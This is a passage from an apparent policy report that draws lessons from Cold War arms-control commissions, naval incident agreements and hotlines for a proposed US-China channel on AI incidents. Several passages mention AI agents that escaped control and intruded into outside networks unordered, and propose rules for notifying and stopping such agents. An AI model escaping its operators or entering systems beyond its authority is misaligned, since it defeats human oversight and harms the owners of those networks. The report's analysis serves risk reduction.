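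The Soviets made the third complaint, which Graybeal considered their only real and legitimate one. From 1973 the Americans put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over the silos of Minuteman missiles while they modernised them. Between four and twelve shelters were up at any time, each for up to four weeks. The Americans said the shelters kept the weather out, but the Soviets objected that they hid the silos from satellites and broke the ban on deliberate concealment. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half, and the Soviets still objected. In May 1979 the Americans stopped using them, and the two sides wrote a ban on such shelters into SALT II, the follow-on treaty. The American explanation may well have been honest, but it did not satisfy the Soviets, who could not check it and needed a change in what their satellites could see.

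The State Department's account lists eight American and six Soviet questions. Buchheim wrote that in every American case either the practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern. He and his colleagues were testifying while the Senate considered SALT II, so they had a reason to present a good record. The late dismantling of old Soviet launchers is a useful check on their claims. In early 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans could complain, that they had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. The State Department says they caught up by 1 June. Yet later that year the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted only 59 of the 67 launchers due for dismantling as fully or essentially finished. The launchers couldn't fire missiles, so the lapse did little military harm, but the problem was less fully resolved than Buchheim's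 statement suggests.

Designers should also expect one side to make some complaints mainly to offset the other's. Buchheim estimated that American and Soviet complaints took up almost equal shares of the time spent on compliance, because the Soviets brought up an American practice whenever their own practices drew too much attention.

### The decline under Reagan

Ronald Reagan's administration took its complaints to the public. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, records four reports to Congress on Soviet non-compliance in three years. One came from an advisory panel that found "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements the Soviet Union had joined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. *Arms Control Discourse* argues that allegations in the press made useful talks in the commission even harder.

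The most serious charge was about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that neither side could use them as the base for a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) sets out the American plan for that autumn's session. American agencies agreed that their commissioner should repeat the president's finding of a violation and demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar. The Soviets had already called dismantling "out of the question". The commissioner was also to avoid detailed technical discussion, and the agencies would not renew an earlier offer of a meeting between experts.

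The agencies agreed on much less when it came to other issues, and a covering note describes them as "highly fractured". For example, the State Department and the Pentagon disagreed about some Bison bombers that the Soviets claimed to have turned into tankers, which would not count towards the SALT II limit. The State Department wanted to negotiate rules for such conversions. The Pentagon refused, because the proposed exchange would also have helped the Soviets to convert old missile submarines, and because it might look like acceptance of Soviet violations.

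Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept" (quoted in Halsted, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*). The White House directive partly supports him because it reports years of exchanges without correction. Later events also supported him on the Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

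Others thought Washington was wasting the commission. A journal article, *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, calls it "little known, poorly understood, and centrally important", and Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, looked for ways to make it more useful. Graybeal had told the Senate in 1979 that its charter was flexible enough to handle urgent matters and even amendments. Halsted, a former official of the US arms control agency, wrote that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to use the body solely for accusations. The 1985 plan partly supports this, but "solely" is too strong, because the agencies recommended letting the commissioner ask how the Soviets converted the bombers and how anyone could tell a tanker from a bomber. In June 1985 the two sides had also signed an understanding that limited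 the simultaneous operation of air defence and anti-missile equipment, a continuation of the old SA-5 problem.

Both camps were partly right. Washington had read the facts about Krasnoyarsk correctly, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up, and more private talks would have given the Soviets more time to build. The bombers are better evidence that Washington underused the commission, because the two governments disagreed about how many aircraft had become tankers, and the commission had settled similar questions before. By 1986 even the right to call an extra session achieved little. Moscow used it that July, after Reagan decided to stop observing the SALT limits, and the session changed neither side's position.

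### What later commissions changed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and its Article XIII set up a Special Verification Commission only to resolve questions about compliance and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. This commission could get facts much more easily, because inspectors could visit missile sites and the two governments sent routine data and notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a separate link between the capitals. But it met only when one side asked. It fell out of use after the inspections ended in 2001, and had not met for more than a decade when the United States called a session in November 2016 over a Russian cruise missile. The dispute continued, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

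New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, again required its Bilateral Consultative Commission to meet at least twice a year unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The commission could make technical changes to the treaty's protocol without the full amendment procedure, provided they did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Either side could also raise any new kind of strategic weapon it believed was emerging, which was more precise than the 1972 heading on changes in the strategic situation. The State Department published the commission's agreements, but the discussions stayed private. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

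### A founding text between allies

The Washington Declaration of April 2023 created the US-South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group in response to South Koreans' doubts that the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend them. In the declaration, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible nuclear use on the Korean Peninsula, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The two governments therefore made different promises, whereas the 1972 texts gave the United States and the Soviet Union identical rights.

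Reassurance also has to be visible. The United States and South Korea publish joint statements and announce exercises to reassure the South Korean public and deter North Korea, whereas the Soviet-American commission usually told the press little more than the dates of its meetings. The two allies signed guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations in July 2024, and their group was still meeting in June 2026. The group rests on a political declaration rather than a treaty, so its legal form is closer to that of the AI talks than the 1972 commission's was.

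### Clauses for a text on AI and nuclear risk

The 1972 commission had a treaty to interpret. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that every American question needed some link to an existing agreement, and that just asking the Soviets what they were doing in some place "would lead to madness". Talks on AI have no such treaty, and the human control commitment is too short to take its place. The drafters therefore have to create a common reference by defining a few terms and listing the events that either side may ask about.

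Both governments have to sign those definitions. In 1972 the Americans failed to get a limit on the size of "light" missiles, so they announced their own definition on the last day of the talks. The Soviets then deployed the much larger SS-19 without breaking the agreement. Graybeal advised never taking the other side's silence for consent. Separate summit readouts have the same weakness as the American announcement, because each binds at most the government that issued it.

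With that settled, seven clauses need a decision.

1. Scope. The text can list subjects, such as AI in missile warning or an AI agent's intrusion into a military network, or it can say "AI risks" and leave it there. A list helps officials to prepare and to turn away irrelevant questions, but it dates quickly. Graybeal also warned that exact limits invite the other side to design around them. A short list, followed by the 1972 phrase about ambiguous situations, would keep most of both advantages.

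2. Exclusions. From 1981 the Americans raised Soviet biological weapons at nine sessions in a row, although the commission's mandate did not cover them, and in spring 1985 the Soviets refused to accept the statement. A written exclusion, for trade disputes or human rights for example, would prevent this sort of ritual. The difficulty is that a government may regard the excluded subject as the cause of the trouble, as Beijing might with American export controls on chips. The text can at least name another channel for it.

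3. Members. Naming the offices that must attend prevents mismatched delegations like those at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. Leaving the choice open suits governments that divide up the work differently. The 1972 memorandum fixed two senior posts and left the rest to each side. A modern version could add that one of the two must come from the armed forces, and that each delegation must include somebody who can read a technical log.

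4. Frequency. If sessions happen only on request, nobody wastes a week on an empty agenda, but asking for one becomes a hostile act and the body may fall asleep, as the INF commission did. A fixed minimum lets officials raise small things. It also gives an angry government something to cancel. Two sessions a year is a reasonable floor, though AI changes fast enough that experts may need to meet in between.

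5. Secrecy. Private sessions allow blunt questions and quiet corrections. They also leave legislators and the public to rely on leaks, and they make it easier for critics to say that officials are hiding violations. The governments could keep discussions private, publish agreed results, and brief named legislators. They could also promise not to publish a complaint until the other side has had a set time to answer it, with an exception for immediate danger.

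6. Special sessions. If both sides must consent, the government with something to hide can refuse. If either can insist, it may call sessions for show. The risk of refusal seems worse, since a pointless session costs only a few days. The 1972 memorandum required a session "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice", which is too loose for an event involving AI. A limit in days would be better, with the emergency line for anything faster.

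7. Duty to answer. Article XIII made information voluntary, and governments sign voluntary clauses more readily. Even a question can give away secrets. In the 1980s Washington objected to the Soviets encrypting data from missile tests, Moscow asked which data it needed, and Washington would not say. A full duty to disclose would make silence more telling, but governments would probably break it when the stakes were highest. It is more realistic to require a reply by a fixed date and leave its contents to the sender. "We do not know yet" would count as a reply, and so would "we will not say".

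## Agreeing rules of conduct and reviewing them every year

Pilots, captains and engineers need rules of conduct, such as how to fly past a foreign warship, in addition to a founding text that sets out when officials can raise a question. Their superiors need to meet regularly to review how well both sides have followed those rules. The United States and the Soviet Union had both the rules and the meetings from 1972, under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and China set up similar meetings in 1998, through the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, but did not write detailed rules until 2014.

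### The 1972 rules

During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States had already proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to agree a text, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

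*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) gives three reasons for the agreement. Both sides feared that a collision between crowded fleets would draw in other ships, Soviet spy ships had become as exposed to harassment as American ones, and relations were improving. A Soviet interpreter also said privately that his admirals worried about inexperienced young captains.

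FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the main rules:

- Ships take steps to avoid collision and do not interfere with the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance and does not "embarrass" it, which in seamen's language means forcing it to take evasive action.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
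- Ships manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals.
- Pilots approach ships and aircraft with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

For almost all of these rules, a lookout can see whether the other side is complying. None of the rules requires a government to explain why its ship is there.

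The Soviets also wanted fixed minimum distances, and the Americans refused. A fixed distance is easier to check than "caution", but a coastal state can use it to push foreign ships away from places where they have a right to be. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks it may be time to adopt fixed distances, because radar and satellite navigation now make them easy to measure. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that Britain and Russia adjusted the safe distances in their own agreement in 2021.

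### How the navies handled a complaint

A navy with a complaint first contacts the other through its naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. The two navies discuss the year's incidents at an annual review, which the countries take turns hosting. Naval officers run these reviews instead of career diplomats, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) calls this one secret of the agreement's success.

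Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel led the American side at the first review, in 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, he told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The meeting led to a protocol in which each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

The review procedure came under strain in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the USS Harlan County was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal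 adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents but declined the usual lavish entertainment, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Reviews changed what both navies did. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. He could admit this because the two navies kept the meetings out of the press, and the US Navy had a stamp for the papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES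 ONLY".

Protesting through the attachés also worked between the annual reviews. In September 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, their ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested as the agreement prescribed, and the American fleet commander recalled that the interference then stopped.

Nearly all this testimony is American. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, points out that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

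### The fall from 100 incidents to 40

The best-known figure about the agreement is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. McVadon was writing 37 years after the signing, and Pedrozo doesn't provide a count from either navy or define an incident.

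In 1985 Lehman said only that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. American officials who dealt with the Soviet navy therefore support the claim that incidents fell, but the exact figures are unreliable. Incidents had also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, so the later fall does not by itself prove that the rules worked.

### The Black Sea collisions and later failures

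On 12 February 1988, two American warships, the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, the belt of water along its coast. Two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through such waters if they do nothing hostile. The Americans had sent the ships to challenge the Soviet position that foreign warships needed permission first.

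The 1972 rules did not help because they applied only on the high seas. Neither crew had misread the other, and the dispute was about which law applied. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. The review had no power to decide the law, and diplomats settled the matter in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In a joint statement, the Soviet Union accepted that warships need neither permission nor prior notice, and the United States in return saw no further need to make the point so provocatively.

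More recent failures have mostly been in the air. Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, about 85% of them air-to-air intercepts. Many intercepts are routine, so not every incident was a violation. The annual reviews became irregular, and as of March 2023 Washington and Moscow had last held one in May 2021.

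### Meetings with few rules

The 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese defence ministries provided for annual consultations on safety at sea and in the air. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because they thought it made China sound like a Cold War enemy. They also left out the detailed rules and the system of signals between ships. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans came to the meetings to work out procedures for crews, while the Chinese saw them as a venue for discussing broader political and military issues. Pedrozo, who served in the Pentagon during the negotiations, complains that Chinese delegates repeatedly used the meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan.

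The worst test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The collision happened over China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and other resources. The United States considers military surveillance there lawful, but China considers it a threat to its security.

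Redden and Saunders write that the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year, but Pedrozo records a special meeting under the 1998 agreement in Guam that September and a working group meeting in Beijing in December. The mechanism therefore brought the two sides together, though five months late, and they still disagreed about whether the plane should have been there.

Two texts filled most of the gap in 2014. In April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao reaffirmed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures. In November the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including the 1972 agreement's ban on simulated attacks. Ten months later the two countries signed an annex with rules for encounters between aircraft, according to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute,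 although Anthony and colleagues write that they never agreed such rules.

Dangerous encounters continued anyway. In December 2022 the United States complained that a Chinese fighter had manoeuvred unsafely near one of its surveillance planes. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, better rules would not have prevented these encounters.

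Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022. Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels, and the working group met again in Hawaii in April 2024. It was still meeting in November 2025. The September 2026 summit package contains no new rules for encounters.

### Whether to copy the 1972 agreement for China

Some of Pedrozo's 2012 case against copying the US-Soviet naval agreement with China is out of date. He argued that an agreement would treat the Chinese navy as the American navy's equal, and he counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. China now has three. The prestige that the Soviet navy gained from its agreement was also useful. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services, which gave Soviet admirals a reason to protect the agreement.

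Pedrozo's point about whom an agreement would bind has held up better. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the Chinese ships that interfered with American ones belonged to civilian agencies. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag a cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing and then stopped in its path. An agreement between navies would not have covered them. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests an accord between the two governments, like the 1972 accord, because Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts. Such an accord could also bind the civilian agencies. Pedrozo doubts that even this would have stopped the cargo ships, and notes that China already has a legal duty to ensure that ships under its flag sail safely.

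He also argues that the 1972 agreement worked because both superpowers wanted their navies to sail freely, whereas China would use a negotiation to demand distances that kept American ships out. McKinney sees Jackson Hole as a model for resolving this. China would openly accept the right of passage, and the United States would quietly use it less provocatively. But the Soviet dispute concerned a narrow coastal belt, while the Chinese one covers much of the water where the two forces meet, so both sides would have to give up more.

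Pedrozo thinks the existing rules are enough. Redden and Saunders agree, and conclude that China sometimes breaks them on purpose, to make surveillance so risky that the Americans stop. They thought this might change within 10 to 15 years, as China's own ships began to operate far from home and needed the same protection. That period is nearly over, and the encounters of 2022 and 2023 show little sign of it.

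On balance, Pedrozo is right that another agreement would do little, especially now that the 2014 memorandum contains much of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. The arrangement with China lacks private handling of complaints, a commitment from the whole government and, above all, a shared wish to avoid the encounters. On escaped AI agents, Washington and Beijing may be closer to where the American and Soviet navies were in 1972, because neither gains from an incident it did not order.

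### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military drones, especially in the air and at sea, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The rules should cover how drones behave, because outsiders can observe that but cannot inspect the code. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, mark drones to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of some places.

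Horowitz and Scharre add a warning from the First World War. Older rules required warships to follow set procedures before attacking merchant ships, but the rules collapsed because submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves. A rule for AI would fail in the same way if following it meant giving up a military advantage or revealing a secret.

The idea had received little attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether it was feasible. At a workshop partly funded by the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument for acting soon, while armed forces are starting to use the technology but have not yet fixed its form.

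Existing rules leave a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart has also urged the United States and its allies to adopt rules for uncrewed systems even if China refuses. That would make American drones more predictable, but it would not give Washington a forum for complaining about Chinese ones.

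These proposals are about vehicles, and software agents are harder to cover. In *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021), Bahney, Reiber and Williams argue that the naval model does not fit computer networks. Networks have no equivalent of the high seas, since every server is in some country and belongs to somebody. Intruders do not make visible manoeuvres, and two intruders who meet on a network are unlikely to cause damage by accident. The disclosures of summer 2026 weaken this last point, because AI agents got into outside systems without anyone ordering them to.

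Alexander Klimburg, who wrote the case in favour, would base the rules on effects rather than on a definition of a cyber weapon. He borrows the naval idea of embarrassment, which would cover, for example, spying so severe that a foreign ministry has to disconnect from the internet and citizens abroad cannot reach it.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one such rule in 1989. Their agreement on dangerous military activities covers interference with command and control networks when it could harm the other side's personnel or damage its equipment (United Nations, 1990). That threshold is too high for nuclear networks, where the rule should prohibit any intrusion, because even a harmless one can look like the start of an attack.

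### Which AI conduct could become a rule

The naval rules worked best where the other side could see a breach without learning any secrets. The table applies that test to AI.

| Conduct | A rule the other side could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agents that can break into networks | Give several days' notice of any test with a live internet connection, and name the addresses it will use | Whether a company runs other tests, and how well it contains them |
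| Drones near nuclear forces | Keep out of agreed areas, such as the approaches to missile submarine bases | How much a drone decides for itself |
| Software agents near nuclear forces | Stay out of missile warning and nuclear command networks | Whether an intruder has entered without leaving a trace |
| AI inside a state's own nuclear command system | None | Whether a person really makes the decision |
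| Escaped agents | Answer a query within a fixed time, stop the agent and hand over agreed records | When the company first knew, and whether the escape was an accident |

Under the rule on escaped agents, the deadline for the company's government runs from the victim's request. If it ran from when the company discovered the escape, only the company would know whether its government was late. The company should still report an escape as soon as it discovers one, but the victim cannot enforce this.

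Both crews see a collision at sea, but after an incident on a network, the victim holds one set of logs and the agent's operator holds another, and either could edit its own. An annual review would therefore need both sets, kept in a format the two sides had agreed beforehand. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a workshop whose participants suggested a shared database of security incidents caused by AI models. They compared the body that would respond to incidents with the emergency teams that already handle cyberattacks. Reviewers could work from such a database, although governments would probably keep the worst cases out of it.

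The review should include some people who run these systems, as the naval reviews included officers who knew what a captain can and cannot do. Many of these operators will work for private companies, which an agreement binding only armed forces would not cover, just as a naval agreement would not have covered the Chinese cargo ships. Each government would have to promise to take responsibility for agents that companies run from its territory, and it would need the domestic legal power to make a company stop one.

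## Building the line for notices and emergency alerts

An annual review is too slow for an event that could become dangerous within hours, so governments also need a line that works between meetings. They use it to send routine notices of planned actions, such as missile tests, so that the other side does not mistake them for attacks. They also use it to send emergency alerts when they need to report an unplanned event or explain a sudden move that might look hostile.

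Washington and Moscow have specific agreements on routine notices. Since 1988, each has had to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each also gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

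Notices like these keep the line ready for emergencies. Every message shows that the equipment works and that somebody is at the other end, and gives the operators practice with the forms. The political effect may matter even more. When messages arrive every day, nobody reads much into one more, but officials will want to discuss the first call in six months before they answer it.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

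The United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, as part of a draft disarmament treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The Soviet draft from the month before had no such proposal. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet embassy in Washington was still sending its messages by commercial telegraph. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office, according to Lawfare. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

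The Washington-Moscow hotline carried typed text, although films show it as a red telephone. Text gives translators time to work and leaders time to think, and it leaves a record.

The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards a war in which the Soviet Union backed the Arab side. President Lyndon Johnson told Premier Alexei Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt's president. The message was useful because the Soviets could check it by watching the aircraft.

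Only the leaders use the hotline, though, which makes it unsuitable for small or frequent messages.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a pair of centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident and host talks on nuclear doctrine. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1987 was much narrower. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the main study of the subject, found that the Soviet side had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* rules out a role in crisis management and makes the centres' main task exchanging notices that other agreements require. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, the American one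 in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence.

According to *NRRC Watch Center*, a State Department description, the American centre works in three eight-hour shifts and always has an officer qualified in Russian on duty. American agencies draft their notices in a fixed format. A watch officer checks each draft against the treaty, other staff review it, and the centre sends it in English by the treaty's deadline. Russian notices arrive in Russian, and the watch officers translate and distribute them to the agencies concerned. If a message is urgent, the officer first telephones the military and intelligence agencies over a secure line. The fixed formats speed up this work because each piece of information has its own place and standard wording, and a computer can translate some notices unaided.

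Message traffic grew as treaties were added. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, it sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, close to the figures for earlier years. Across all its agreements and partners, it handled about 5,000 notices that year. Operators at both ends also test the link to Moscow every two hours.

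Gottemoeller, a former senior American arms control official, and Zhukov admit that the volume of messages doesn't prove that the centres make war less likely, so they rely on two episodes. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, but the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the Russians about the new alert level through the centre and added, "This is not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, but the 1987 agreement allows either side to send additional messages as a gesture of goodwill.

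In the second episode, in January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible missile. The Norwegians had told the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the cases from which they could order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through the Russian centre, which is in the defence ministry. That seems likely, though nobody knows why the notice got lost. The failure occurred between two Russian ministries, through no fault of the Norwegians.

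Neither episode shows that the centres can do much about deliberate acts. The United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the list of subjects in 2013. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this route to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the election. Washington already believed it knew what Russia was doing, so it was not asking for an explanation. Moscow's reply was reportedly noncommittal. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre exchanged only 26 cyber notices, including those with European partners. A line used only for cyber incidents would have carried almost no messages, but messages on other subjects kept this one in working order.

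Most of the traffic with Russia ended in 2023, when Moscow suspended its participation in New START. That December, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reported that officials expected Russian notices to total less than 10% of their 2019 number. Russia still sent occasional notices of missile launches, and the test messages continued as before. A year later, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) listed missile launches, chemical weapons and cyber incidents among the subjects the centre dealt with for all its partners.

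New START expired in February 2026, but its notices had already stopped, so the expiry probably took little traffic off the line. The agreements on the centres (1987), exercises (1990) and launches are separate from New START, and the first two have no end date. The two centres should therefore still be exchanging launch notices, exercise notices and tests, though the officials' figures date from 2023.

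### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Both have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. The defence line went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

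The balloon episode followed the same pattern. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

That explanation differs from Carla Freeman's, which was that Chinese officials have to wait for the leadership to settle on a response. Both may be true, but they need different solutions. If officials are waiting for permission, the leadership can give it in advance for certain kinds of message, but that won't help much if Beijing is showing its anger by refusing calls.

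A written line would help a little in either case, because a message arrives whether or not anyone has agreed to receive it. A call between two ministers requires both to agree, and Elmgren and Koh note that the defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set one up. The Chinese side might still not reply to a written message, but its officers would have the American account while they decided what to do.

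The comparison with Moscow suggests, but does not prove, that routine traffic matters. The US-Russian line, which carried thousands of routine messages, kept working during the war in Ukraine, while the US-Chinese lines, which carried almost none, failed during the balloon incident. But Washington and Moscow also had decades of practice and much larger arsenals, which may also explain the difference. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant oversight by superiors, and more traffic would not change this quickly.

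### What the two governments agreed in 2026

On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that the Chinese account of the talks mentioned AI without any specifics. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the talks did not cover export controls on chips, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

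By the end of that week's summit, China and the United States had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of the Chinese text published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American text is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. They are nearly identical, but the American text has "SI incidents" and puts the next exchange under the AI Dialogue "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November. Each text covers the channel in a single sentence that does not define an incident, name an office or set a deadline.

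The two governments have agreed to speed up work on a separate planned memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A week after the summit, Bessent still described the channel's procedure as something he planned to propose. He told Axios he thought Beijing would agree, and that his talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). So the presidents had apparently agreed to have a channel and left the rest to their officials.

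Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he limited the alerts to "serious" incidents, a qualification missing from both September texts.

The main questions were still open on 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents each side should report, or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

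Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving "its" models. That works when an American company runs its own model on its own computers, but many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If a criminal group in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know less about the attack than Washington. It would make more sense for each government to report what it knows, whoever built the model.

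### The trigger and the first message

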